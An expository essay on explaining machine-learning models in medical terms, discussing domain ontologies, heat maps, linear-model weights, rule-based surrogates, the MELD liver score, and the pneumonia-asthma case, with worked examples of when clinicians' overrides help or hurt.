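# Explaining machine-learning models in the terms of the field that uses them, with medicine as the demanding case

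## Domain ontologies, model internals and what counts as a foreign term

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of telling people why a trained machine-learning model gives the answers it does. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers in the model until its answers are mostly right, instead of writing its rules themselves. A person who reads the finished numbers learns nothing from them, so the model needs a separate explanation. Researchers disagree about what language that explanation should use. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) argue in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* that a model is explainable only if its description uses the terms of the domain, meaning the field that uses the model, such as radiology or lending. Some critics reply that models pick up patterns no field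 has a word for yet, so people will have to coin new terms. Others would rather have proof that a model works than any explanation of it. Much of the argument concerns medicine, where doctors already have a large, carefully maintained vocabulary and mistakes can kill.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model designed to distinguish melanoma, the cancer behind most skin-cancer deaths, from nevi, which are ordinary moles. The model receives a photograph taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures in the skin too fine for the naked eye, and outputs a probability of melanoma. It is built on ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network with fifty layers.

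### What training produces

The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. At ResNet50's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers, called weights, number roughly 25 million and stay the same from one photograph to the next. The intermediate results are the network's internal activity, or activations, and change with every photograph. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The last step produces one number between 0 and 1, the probability of melanoma.

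A training program sets the weights. It runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the output with the label, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with the other photographs and goes through the whole collection many times.

In the simplest version of this procedure, the only dermatological words are the two labels, "melanoma" and "nevus". The training data doesn't describe pigment or borders, so no weight or activation is labelled with a dermatological term. An activation might rise for irregular brown lines, hair or a mixture of the two, and a researcher has to run experiments to find out which. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) similarly points out that DR-CAML, a network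 that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge notes, has over six million weights and that nobody can make intuitive sense of any single one.

Training a model without the field's terms need not hurt its performance. Chanda and colleagues trained one network on the labels alone and another that also learned from dermatologists' notes on the visual signs in each image. The first reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on melanomas and on nevi) of 80% and the second 81%, a difference well within the margin of error.

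### Writing down a field's concepts

Dermatologists do have words for what they see, and several groups have put those words into a form software can process. A domain ontology records a field's concepts and the relations between them. Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe the parts of an ontology using a toy example about a university. Its core is a hierarchy that places concepts under broader ones. A professor, for example, is a kind of researcher, and a researcher is a kind of person. Other relations, such as "supervised by" and "collaborates with", link concepts across the hierarchy. Logical rules, called axioms, restrict how these relations behave. "Supervised by" runs only one way, so if Mike supervises Bob, Bob cannot supervise Mike, while "collaborates with" runs both ways. The ontology also separates general statements (every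 professor is a researcher) from statements about individuals (Mike is a professor).

An ontology fragment for skin lesions needs only five lines. Two belong to SNOMED CT, a general clinical terminology, and the coding site Find-A-Code reproduces their entries in *Malignant melanoma of skin* and *Malignant melanoma of skin of hand*. Two follow *DEVO* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an ontology of the patterns visible through a dermatoscope, built from a list of terms that specialists had agreed on at a consensus conference. The remaining line is from D3X, an extension of DEVO that links patterns to diagnoses, introduced in *Dermoscopy Differential Diagnosis Explorer (D3X) Ontology to Aggregate and Link Dermoscopic Patterns* (Lin, Amith and colleagues, 2024).

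| Concept | Relation | Concept | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| malignant melanoma of skin | is a kind of | melanocytic tumor of skin | SNOMED CT |
| malignant melanoma of skin | has finding site | skin structure | SNOMED CT |
| pigment network | is a kind of | network pattern | DEVO |
| atypical pigment network | has lines of | variable width | DEVO |
| angular lines | is a marker for | lentigo maligna | D3X |

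Melanocytes are the skin's pigment cells. A pigment network is a mesh of dark lines around paler holes, and lentigo maligna is an early melanoma that has not yet grown below the skin's outer layer. Software can use the statements in an ontology to infer facts that nobody typed in. For example, SNOMED CT places melanocytic tumors, which include melanomas, under neoplasms of skin, so a search of patient records for skin neoplasms also returns the melanomas.

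Philosophers use "ontology" to mean the study of what exists, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi capitalize the word in that sense to distinguish it from the sense used here. A philosopher might ask whether a pigment network is a thing in its own right or just an arrangement of pigment. The makers of a domain ontology can skip that question and record that dermatologists have the concept and how they connect it with others.

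Medicine has many such vocabularies, for different jobs. SNOMED CT lets software represent clinical information consistently in electronic health records, and it is used in more than eighty countries, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is used to record, report and analyse data on illness and death. Its eleventh revision took effect in January 2022, according to WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). RadLex gives radiologists a common set of terms for their reports, and its publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), puts the number of terms at over 75,000. The American College of Radiology's *BI-RADS* standardises the wording of breast-imaging reports and the final assessment each report must reach. The dermoscopic criteria are visual signs that help doctors tell melanomas from harmless moles.

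For the melanoma model, the dermoscopic criteria matter far more than the rest. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *ICD-Code C43* shows that the older ICD-10 divides melanoma of the skin by site, such as lip, eyelid, ear or trunk, and doesn't describe what the lesion looks like. SNOMED CT records the site and the type of tissue change, and Lin and colleagues could match only 53% of the diagnoses in D3X to it. Chanda and colleagues therefore compiled their own list. It has ten criteria for melanoma, including "thick reticular or branched lines" and black dots at the lesion's periphery, and a separate set for nevi, including a single pattern in a single colour.

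Even within this small vocabulary, dermatologists differ in the terms they use. Some prefer metaphors ("leaf-like areas", "blue-white veil"), which are easy to learn but sometimes ambiguous. Others build descriptions from a few basic elements such as lines, dots and circles. These descriptions are more exact but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, become long and cumbersome for complicated structures.

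### One prediction in three languages

Suppose the model outputs 0.83 for a mole on a patient's back. The three explanations below are invented, but each is of a common type. Bold type marks the foreign terms, those with no meaning in the domain.

In the model's own terms:

> The **activations** of the last **hidden layer**, multiplied by the **output weights** and added up, gave a **logit** of 1.59, which the **sigmoid function** turns into 0.83. **Unit 1,204** contributed most.

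As a heat map:

> A copy of the photograph has a colour overlay that is red at the lower left edge of the lesion and blue elsewhere. Red marks the areas with the highest **class-activation score**.

In dermoscopic terms:

> The lesion has an atypical pigment network at its lower left edge and a blue-white veil over its raised centre. Both are signs of melanoma.

A dermatologist could do nothing with an explanation in model terms, even if an engineer could check it line by line. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an explanation a quasi-explanation if it contains any foreign terms, such as distances, weights or hidden layers.

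The heat map is a harder case. Grad-CAM, the method that Chanda and colleagues used, starts from a late layer whose activations still form small grids that line up with regions of the photograph. It weights each grid by how much the melanoma score would rise if the grid's values rose, then adds up the weighted grids and stretches the result over the photograph as colour. The dermatologist can read a place on the lesion off the picture, and such places belong to dermatology, but the quantity that the colour represents does not. Chanda and colleagues object that such a map shows which area affected the output but not why. A dermatologist who finds irregular lines in the red area will assume that the lines drove the output, though the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark.

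The dermoscopic version has no foreign terms. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network as one whose lines vary more than usual in colour, thickness and spacing, so a second doctor can look at the lesion and disagree that its network is atypical. The terms are also linked to other medical knowledge. *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma* reports that a blue-white veil corresponds to thickened outer skin above sheets of heavily pigmented cells, which a pathologist can look for under the microscope.

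The boundary is less clear than the bold type suggests, because familiar terms can combine into something foreign. Kovalerchuk and colleagues observe that blood pressure and temperature are both medical terms but their sum is not. They also note that a doctor is sure that high blood pressure bears on heart disease, but much less sure at what figure "high" begins. The dermoscopic explanation above has the same problem, because it calls a network atypical without stating how much variation in the lines the program required.

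A term can appear in a domain ontology and still be foreign to the field. For their ontology DEVO, Zhang and colleagues borrowed the word "stroke", meaning the outline of a shape, from a web graphics standard. All three experts who reviewed DEVO had trouble with the term, since a lesion can have a sharp edge without having an outline. Foreign terms can also become native. Kovalerchuk and colleagues define them as terms with no meaning in the domain "yet", so a field can still adopt a word once its members have found a use for it.

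### Scope, timing and truth

Each of those explanations is local, meaning it concerns one photograph. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the photographs, for example "the output rises with the number of colours in the lesion". A dermatologist diagnosing a patient needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to install the system would also want a global one. Chanda and colleagues make a similar distinction, and consider analyses of a whole dataset useful for quality control but unsuitable for helping with a diagnosis.

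Researchers can train a network first and explain it afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation, or they can build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. The system of Chanda and colleagues is partly readable. Its network predicts each melanoma sign separately, and a simple rule then diagnoses melanoma if at least two signs are present. Concept bottleneck models generalize this structure by predicting named concepts first and computing the answer from those concepts alone. Post hoc methods are much more common. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 29 studies on explaining models that work from dermoscopic images, and 27 of those studies used post hoc methods. One likely reason is that these methods don't need experts to annotate thousands of images.

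One post hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one. Wood-Doughty and colleagues did this for DR-CAML. They ran it on the hospital notes, saved its probabilities for each of 8,922 codes, and fitted one linear model per code to predict those probabilities from the words in the note. They did not use the correct codes to fit the linear models.

A surrogate is usually judged by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original model. Because DR-CAML outputs probabilities, Wood-Doughty and colleagues instead measured how well the two models' outputs correlated on unseen notes. The correlation was 0.79 on one standard measure and 0.50 on another that compares only rankings. They call the result "quite faithful", which seems generous for the lower figure. They give sounder practical advice, which is to check that the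 two models agree on an important prediction before using the surrogate to explain it.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model computes, and plausible if an expert finds it convincing. The explanation in model terms is faithful but worthless to a dermatologist. A fluent paragraph about pigment networks would be plausible but unfaithful if it came from a program with no connection to the model's calculations. Only people can judge plausibility, but faithfulness can be tested on the model itself. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that the heat map marked as important and measured how much the output changed, reasoning that it should change a lot if those pixels mattered.

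High fidelity does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Suppose the melanoma network responds mainly to the rulers that doctors lay beside lesions they find suspicious. A surrogate that uses only dermoscopic signs could still match the network's outputs closely, because the lesions with rulers are mostly the ones with suspicious signs. A dermatologist would find every line of the surrogate convincing but would not learn from it that the network relies on rulers.

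## The case for explaining models only in the field's own terms

A dermatologist could fully understand a surrogate and still have good reason to reject it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues therefore separate understanding a model from accepting it, and they sort models into three grades. A quasi-explainable model comes with a quasi-explanation. An explainable model contains no terms foreign to the field, so an expert understands it and can apply it to a new case. It becomes an explained model once the expert also accepts it because it is accurate enough and fits knowledge from outside the dataset, such as a known cause.

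A doctor might read a rule such as "if the first measurement is above 5, the second below 7 and the third above 10, the patient has the disease", follow it perfectly, and have no idea why it should work. Kovalerchuk and colleagues compare this with Kepler, whose laws described the planets' orbits decades before Newton's physics accounted for them. A model can be useful for years while it is merely explainable. They want people to keep building quasi-explainable models, but object to treating quasi-explanations as the end of the job, especially in fields like medicine where errors can do serious harm.

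### A radiologist's rules and the data's rules

Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest making an explainable model an explained one by building a second model from what the expert knows. A radiologist states classification rules in words such as "large" and "high". A program separately extracts rules from past cases, using numerical thresholds instead of those words. The radiologist compares the two sets and accepts or rejects the program's rules.

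Few experts can state their rules on request, so someone has to draw the rules out with questions. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, describe a way to do this without exhausting the expert. They call the result an expert mental model and want to give it to language models so that the output doesn't rest on guesses about how a particular expert decides.

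The worked example is a research team deciding whether to bid for a grant. Seven yes-or-no factors produce 128 possible situations. The method needs fewer questions because it assumes monotonicity, meaning that an improvement in any factor never makes the decision worse. Suppose the expert turns down a bid that doesn't fit the funder's call but is strong on the other six factors. Any other bid that lacks this fit is no better, so one answer settles all 64 situations without it. In the worked example, four answers settle 83 of the 128 situations.

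Kovalerchuk's group had already used the method on mammograms in the 1990s. A radiologist had to decide whether to suspect cancer and whether to order a biopsy, based on 11 yes-or-no features. Asking about every combination of features for both decisions would have taken 4,096 questions, but the radiologist answered fewer than 40, in under an hour.

One rule mined from 156 past cases linked the density and volume of calcifications (specks of calcium in the breast) to malignancy. The radiologist had no such rule and considered it risky without further evidence. The radiologist's closest rule also required the specks to have an irregular shape. This is probably the best argument for explaining models in the field's own terms, because a doctor could find a questionable rule and say what was missing from it, which nobody can do with a neural network's hidden layer.

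In the same work, however, the radiologist's own rules matched the radiologist's diagnoses in only 18 of 30 cases. In the other 12, the radiologist had relied on features outside the agreed list of 11. This was a small test with one radiologist, but it suggests that an expert's stated vocabulary can leave out much of what the expert uses. The comparison also can't establish which set of rules is right when the two conflict, so a radiologist who rejects an unfamiliar rule may be discarding either a fluke in the data or a real discovery.

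Medical factors are not always monotonic. Blood sodium, for example, is dangerous when it is too high and when it is too low, so a higher level does not consistently raise or lower the risk. Kovalerchuk and Fegley propose rewording such factors until they are monotonic, which here might mean asking whether sodium is outside the normal range. They limit the method to decisions for which this is plausible.

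### Heat maps and the concept of a mast

Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue against heat maps with the example of a network that labels a picture "boat". A heat map highlights a group of pixels, and people who see a mast there feel that they have an explanation, but they supplied the concept of a mast themselves. The heat map contains only positions and intensities, so a person who had never heard of masts would learn only that a certain patch of the picture mattered. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call this explaining one black box with another.

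They apply the same reasoning to radiology. Engineers can describe how they found the pixels highlighted in a heat map, for example by tracing the network's calculation backwards. But the radiologist wants to know why those pixels are the right ones, and the answer has to involve something like a tumor. If the radiologist sees no tumor in the highlighted area, the heat map provides no further explanation.

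A heat map also doesn't show which alternative the model's answer is being compared with. For a handwritten 3, a good heat map can mark the parts that distinguish it from an 8 or a 9, but those parts are much less help to someone who wonders why the digit isn't a 2.

The boat example shows that a heat map is incomplete, but not that it is useless to experts, who can interpret it using concepts they already have. They could still misread it, as in the melanoma example, if the network responded to a ruler in the same area as the lesion.

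### Adding unlike measurements

The objection to linear models is more surprising, because many textbooks treat these models as easy to interpret. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that the total usually means nothing in the field where the model is used. For example, a weighted sum of blood pressure and temperature isn't a medical quantity.

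Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025) argue for this in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* with an invented formula for heart disease. It divides body weight by a mixture of age and smoking status, then subtracts 9.04 times cholesterol. However well the formula predicted, a cardiologist could not compare it with anything in cardiology.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues go further and ask what a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure could mean, even though both are pressures. This is a poor example, because doctors routinely estimate mean arterial pressure by adding a third of the systolic pressure to two thirds of the diastolic. In intensive care, they adjust treatment to keep it above a target.

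Another, more general reply is that a linear model's weights convert each measurement into points on a common scale before the model adds them, so it never adds raw pressure to raw temperature. Whether the total means anything then depends on what the points measure.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider such a case, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP breaks a predicted mortality rate of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, one number for each of four named attributes. They ask why a doctor should accept those numbers and why adding them makes sense. The addition seems defensible, since all four numbers are contributions to a mortality rate. It is harder to answer their other complaint, that a doctor has nothing in medical knowledge to check the 2.5 against.

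### Weights that change with the units

People often read the weights of a linear model as a ranking of importance. Kovalerchuk and colleagues show that the ranking can depend on the choice of units. Their example uses an object's length and its mass, and the numbers here are invented to fit it. Suppose the model computes

score = 0.5 × length in decimetres + 2 × mass in kilograms.

The weight on mass is four times the weight on length, so mass looks more important. Now measure length in metres. Every length becomes a tenth of its old figure, so the weight has to become ten times larger to keep the scores the same:

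score = 5 × length in metres + 2 × mass in kilograms.

Length now looks two and a half times as important as mass, though the model gives the same score to every object as before.

The usual reply is to standardise the variables, which does remove the unit problem. Each variable is divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the data. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 4 decimetres, the weight per standard deviation is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and in metres it is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the masses have a standard deviation of half a kilogram, their weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Length is therefore twice as important as mass in either unit.

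Standardising instead makes a variable's weight depend on how much that variable varies in the data. In a second collection of objects whose lengths vary half as much, the standardised weight on length falls to 1, the same as the other variable's, although the equation hasn't changed. Likewise, a hospital whose patients all have similar blood pressures would conclude that blood pressure matters less than a hospital with more varied patients would. Doctors avoid this problem with bone density by reporting it in standard deviations of a fixed reference population, but most measurements have no such convention.

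Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose "insensitivity units" instead. An expert decides how large a difference in each variable has to be before it matters, perhaps 2 metres and 5 kilograms. The researchers show that the ranking can still flip if the expert picks 25 kilograms rather than 5. But an expert can defend that choice with reasons from the domain, which nobody can do for the spread of a particular dataset.

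The objection is to the ranking, but a linear model has other content that readers can interpret. In the example, one extra metre of length raises the score as much as 2.5 extra kilograms. This equivalence holds in decimetres too, and it uses only the field's own terms.

### Replacing the line with steps

Kovalerchuk and colleagues prefer to convert a linear model into rules. Suppose two measurements each run from 0 to 10, and the model puts a case in class 1 if they add up to more than 10. On a 10 by 10 square, the boundary is a diagonal line, which the conversion replaces with a staircase. With five steps, the rules are as follows.

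| First measurement | Class 1 if the second measurement is above |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 | 7 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 6 to 8 | 3 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 |

Each step crosses the diagonal at its midpoint and leaves a triangle on either side where the rule and the equation disagree. Each triangle has an area of 0.5, so the ten triangles cover 5 of the square's 100 units, or 5%. With ten steps, the area of disagreement falls to 2.5%. A case with measurements of 5.8 and 4.6 lies in one of the triangles. The equation puts it in class 1 because its measurements sum to 10.4, but the rule for first measurements from 4 to 6 puts it in class 2 because its second measurement is not above 5.

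The number of rules is a bigger worry than the error. One of the paper's main test datasets, the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, has nine attributes. Dividing eight of them into five intervals each, with a threshold on the ninth, takes 5⁸ = 390,625 rules.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues accept that the set of rules can be large, but say nobody has to read it all. A program can generate the one rule that applies to a given patient. Before anyone relies on the model, a user can judge whether the rules for some randomly chosen test cases make sense.

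Rules work well for a single patient, because a doctor can check two or even nine conditions against the patient's chart. The total number of rules is also less of a problem than it looks, since the 683 patients in the breast-cancer data can fall under at most 683 of them. But the trade-off between the measurements, which is obvious from the equation, is hard to see when reading one rule at a time. A doctor who sees a threshold of 5 for one patient and 7 for the next would need several more patients to work out that a higher value on one measurement makes up for a lower value on the other. The rules are also still a surrogate, and in the five-step example they match the model on 95% of cases if cases are spread evenly over the square.

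Snyder and colleagues avoid this explosion in the number of rules by learning rules directly from the data. Their "hyperblocks" are boxes that set a lower and an upper limit on each attribute, and the program deletes any limit it can remove without letting in a training case from the wrong class. On the breast-cancer data they needed about 10 boxes with 28 conditions in total, and reached an average accuracy of 96.6%. A random forest, a far less readable model that combines many decision trees, reached 96.9%. One box with only four conditions covered 93% of the benign cases. The 390,625 rules come from imitating a slanted boundary, so a model that starts out as rules may not need as many.

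Internally, Snyder and colleagues' method still uses some of the techniques they criticise. It rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and uses the weights of a linear model to decide which limits to try deleting first. Patients who fall outside every box get the majority label of the most similar past patients, with similarity thresholds of a quarter of a standard deviation.

Rules also use the model's inputs as their vocabulary. Snyder and colleagues also tried hyperblocks on images of handwritten digits, whose 784 attributes are the brightnesses of individual pixels. Nobody describes a digit by conditions on single pixels. A dermatoscope photograph would pose the same problem, unless another program first identified pigment networks and veils in the pixels.

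### A weighted sum that doctors use every day

Liver specialists rely on a formula that seems to break all of these rules. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) estimates how soon a patient with a failing liver is likely to die. It uses three blood tests. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears, the international normalized ratio (INR) rises when blood clots too slowly, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The original formula, as printed in *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)*, is

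MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Results below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. For a patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.5, the terms are 3.88 for creatinine, 4.15 for bilirubin and 4.54 for INR. With the constant, the score is 19.0.

The sum in the formula has a clinical meaning, although by the standard of Kovalerchuk and colleagues it looks like a quasi-explanation, because doctors don't think in logarithms of creatinine. In *A model to predict poor survival in patients undergoing transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunts*, Malinchoc, Kamath, Gordon and colleagues (2000) followed 231 patients after a procedure that opens a channel through the liver to relieve pressure in its veins. They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies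 the rate of death. MELD is a rescaled version of their score, and ten extra points on its scale multiply the death rate by about 2.7. A calculator in MSD Manuals' *TIPS Risk predictor / Survival predictor* converts the original score into a probability. For the patient above, it gives a 47% chance of surviving 90 days after the procedure if the liver disease is viral.

The decimetre objection doesn't apply to MELD either, because the formula uses the logarithm of creatinine. Creatinine figures are 88.4 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre, which adds the same amount to the logarithm for every patient. Switching units therefore changes only the constant at the end of the formula, not creatinine's weight of 9.57.

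The history of MELD is awkward for the view that models should be explained only in the field's own terms. According to *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*, the US transplant system previously used the Child-Pugh score in deciding who gets a liver. That score included ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure), terms that every liver specialist knows. But grading these conditions is subjective, and in 2002 the system switched to the MELD formula because it needed only laboratory values and gave reproducible results.

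Doctors have also criticised and repaired the formula. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, from the network that runs the US transplant waiting list, describes a fault in how MELD treated women. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. The score therefore understated their risk. MELD 3.0, introduced in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women. A patient with the three results above, a blood sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.5 now scores 19.2 if male and 20.5 if female.

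The magazine Hep reported that, in the following year, the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days of joining the list fell from 14.4% to 9.1%. The figure for men also fell, from 9.9% to 7.7%, partly because more livers became available, so the new formula can't account for all of the improvement.

The repairs have made MELD harder to read. MELD-Na, which became the US standard in 2016, added blood sodium. MELD 3.0 added albumin and terms that multiply two measurements, such as the shortfall in sodium times the logarithm of bilirubin, a product with no everyday clinical name. The gain in accuracy was small. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* cites a c-statistic of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives.

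The MELD score has become an ordinary clinical term. Sierra (2026), in *How ALD Reshaped the Liver Transplant Waitlist, With Leandro Sierra, MD*, treats higher MELD scores simply as a sign that patients were sicker when they joined the list. The term has also spread to cardiology, where *Diuretic Response Prediction With MELD Score in Heart Failure* describes the score as a measure of strain on the heart and kidneys.

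A foreign term can therefore become a domain term through use, here in about two years. Kovalerchuk and colleagues' definition allows for this, but it means their rule can exclude a term only until doctors get used to it. They could fairly reply that MELD has advantages few machine-learning models share. Its inputs are three standard blood tests, its output is a risk of death, and anyone can do the calculation on paper. An activation in a hidden layer has none of these advantages. MELD also fits their top grade surprisingly well, since doctors accept it on the basis of both its accuracy and what they know about livers and kidneys. A model can apparently be explained in their sense even if its formula contains foreign terms.

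Their step rules would be a poor substitute here, because a waiting list has to rank patients and a small set of rules would leave many patients tied.

### Testing whether people understand a model

To avoid relying on impressions of whether a model is understandable, Kovalerchuk and colleagues borrow a test from Donald Michie, an early artificial-intelligence researcher. In 1988 Michie set three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong standard if it also states in symbols what it has learned. It meets the ultra-strong standard if it teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the data.

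In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave a measurable definition of a model's comprehensibility: the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. They also defined inspection time, or how long people study the model, and textual complexity, or how many symbols it contains. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which participants could not reliably work out a concept about how things were related from examples alone, but could apply a definition that a logic-based learning program had found.

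Success depends on how the program communicates. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing which examples to learn from.

This test would probably favour a single step rule over an equation, and either of them over 390,625 rules. MELD would do badly, because hardly anyone can work out logarithms from memory, and doctors use a calculator. The explanation can use any vocabulary, even invented words, as long as people can learn the words and apply them accurately. Michie's standard therefore supports requiring that experts understand a model, but not that it be explained only in their existing terms.

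### Questions the authors leave open

Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask how many terms from outside the field an explanation can contain and still be useful, but they don't give a number. They dismiss the usual advice, that an explanation should make sense to the expert, as too vague to apply. Using only terms from the domain ontology isn't a complete answer either. They admit that some of those terms explain little, and that a physician and a hospital's staffing planner need different explanations. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that people don't automatically understand an ontology, which may itself need explaining.

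They also ask what to do when experts strongly disagree. Kovalerchuk and Fegley later offered some procedures. Suppose two experts accept a case and a third rejects it. The group can vote, or it can ask the dissenter for reasons and defer to the dissenter if that person knows more about the situation. Sometimes the experts find through discussion that the description of the case lacks a factor, and they all agree once it is added. Adding a factor changes the list of terms, so the vocabulary for explaining a model may depend on which experts took part.

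The 2020 survey's other open question concerns domains with little theory, such as predicting how viewers will rate a new film. A model of film ratings is explainable if it uses only familiar words like "director" and "genre". But it is explained only if it fits what experts know about why people like films, and they may not know enough to check it.

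## Why costly errors strengthen the requirement, and why medicine is the standard example

A model that mispredicts a film's rating does little damage, even if no expert can explain it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues hold that describing a model in domain terms is "much more critical" where errors have serious consequences, and they give medicine as the example. They don't argue for this claim, but they add that a model of patients' risk of death needs a better explanation than a model that places advertisements does. In their view, a medical model needs an explanation that is true to its inner workings, unlike a program that accurately reads laser-printed text.

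The missing argument is probably that every model makes mistakes, and explanations in the field's own terms help users catch them. The case for such explanations is therefore stronger when mistakes do more harm. A dermatologist who sees only "melanoma, 0.83" can't tell whether the prediction is wrong without diagnosing the lesion from scratch. If the output also includes the evidence for the prediction, such as an atypical pigment network at the lower left edge, the dermatologist can look there and may find that the network is regular. Weights and activations wouldn't help, because the dermatologist can't check them against the patient.

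The first step of the argument is too strong. A dermatologist can catch some of a model's mistakes by examining the lesion independently, so an explanation helps only with the mistakes the dermatologist would otherwise miss. The argument is also incomplete, because a doctor who checks a model's reasons will sometimes reject a correct answer.

### When checking a model makes things worse

Here is an invented example. A model is wrong in 10% of cases. A doctor reads its explanation each time, corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and wrongly overrides a share *r* of the right ones. The share of final answers that are wrong is then

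0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × r.

The first term counts the model's mistakes that the doctor missed, and the second counts the mistakes that the doctor introduced. For 1,000 patients:

| Doctor's checking | Model's mistakes left | New mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 (10%) |
| c = 50%, r = 2% | 50 | 18 | 68 (6.8%) |
| c = 50%, r = 8% | 50 | 72 | 122 (12.2%) |

The doctor in the last row catches half of the model's mistakes and overrides only 8% of its right answers, but accepting every answer would have led to fewer mistakes. The model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so even a low rate of wrong overrides can add more mistakes than the doctor catches. Checking reduces mistakes only if *r* is less than a ninth of *c*, or about 5.6% here.

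This condition gets stricter as models improve. A model that errs in 2% of cases gives 49 right answers for every wrong one. If a doctor catches half of its mistakes but also overrides more than about 1% of its right answers, the doctor adds more errors than they remove. An explanation that helped doctors with an older model could therefore do harm with a more accurate one.

Per 1,000 patients, the doctor in the second row prevents 32 mistakes and the one in the third row adds 22. If every mistake costs $100, the first doctor saves $3,200 and the other loses $2,200. If every mistake costs $100,000, the saving is $3.2 million and the loss is $2.2 million. A higher cost per mistake increases the loss as well as the saving, so it can't make a bad explanation good.

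The cost of a mistake determines whether a good explanation is worth paying for. If checking takes $20 of a doctor's time per patient and prevents 0.032 mistakes per patient, it pays for itself once a mistake costs more than $625. A badly placed advertisement costs far less than that and a missed melanoma far more. I think this part of the claim about costly errors is right, but it holds only for explanations that help the expert tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only changes how much doctors trust the model lowers both *c* and *r* when trust rises and raises both when it falls.

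Real mistakes are not all equally harmful. An unnecessary biopsy leaves a small scar, while a missed melanoma can kill. If the 72 new mistakes in the last row were all harmless moles sent for biopsy, a hospital might accept them in exchange for finding a few more melanomas early. If they were melanomas that the doctor dismissed as moles, the checking would put patients' lives at risk. Only trials with clinicians can establish the values of *c* and *r* for a particular explanation, and which kind of mistake it produces.

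### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues (2015) recount the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate model was a neural network with a c-statistic of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a type of linear model.

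Another method in the comparison learned written rules from patient records. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors found this absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

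The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The network had learned from similar records and had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could read it to check. The researchers could have dealt with the asthma pattern easily, but they worried more about similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which has a curve for each factor showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the readings from all the curves. Their version also had terms for some pairs of factors. It reached a c-statistic of 0.86, slightly better than a random forest on the same data. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but this time a doctor could see that on the curve, and the researchers could remove or redraw the curve without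 retraining the rest of the model. Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that fields such as cancer diagnosis shouldn't have to choose between accuracy and readability, and this model provided both.

The additive model fits awkwardly with their definition of a quasi-explanation, since it adds up contributions from unlike measurements. But the doctors could find the fault even if the total meant nothing, because they only needed to see that the contribution labeled "asthma" had the wrong sign.

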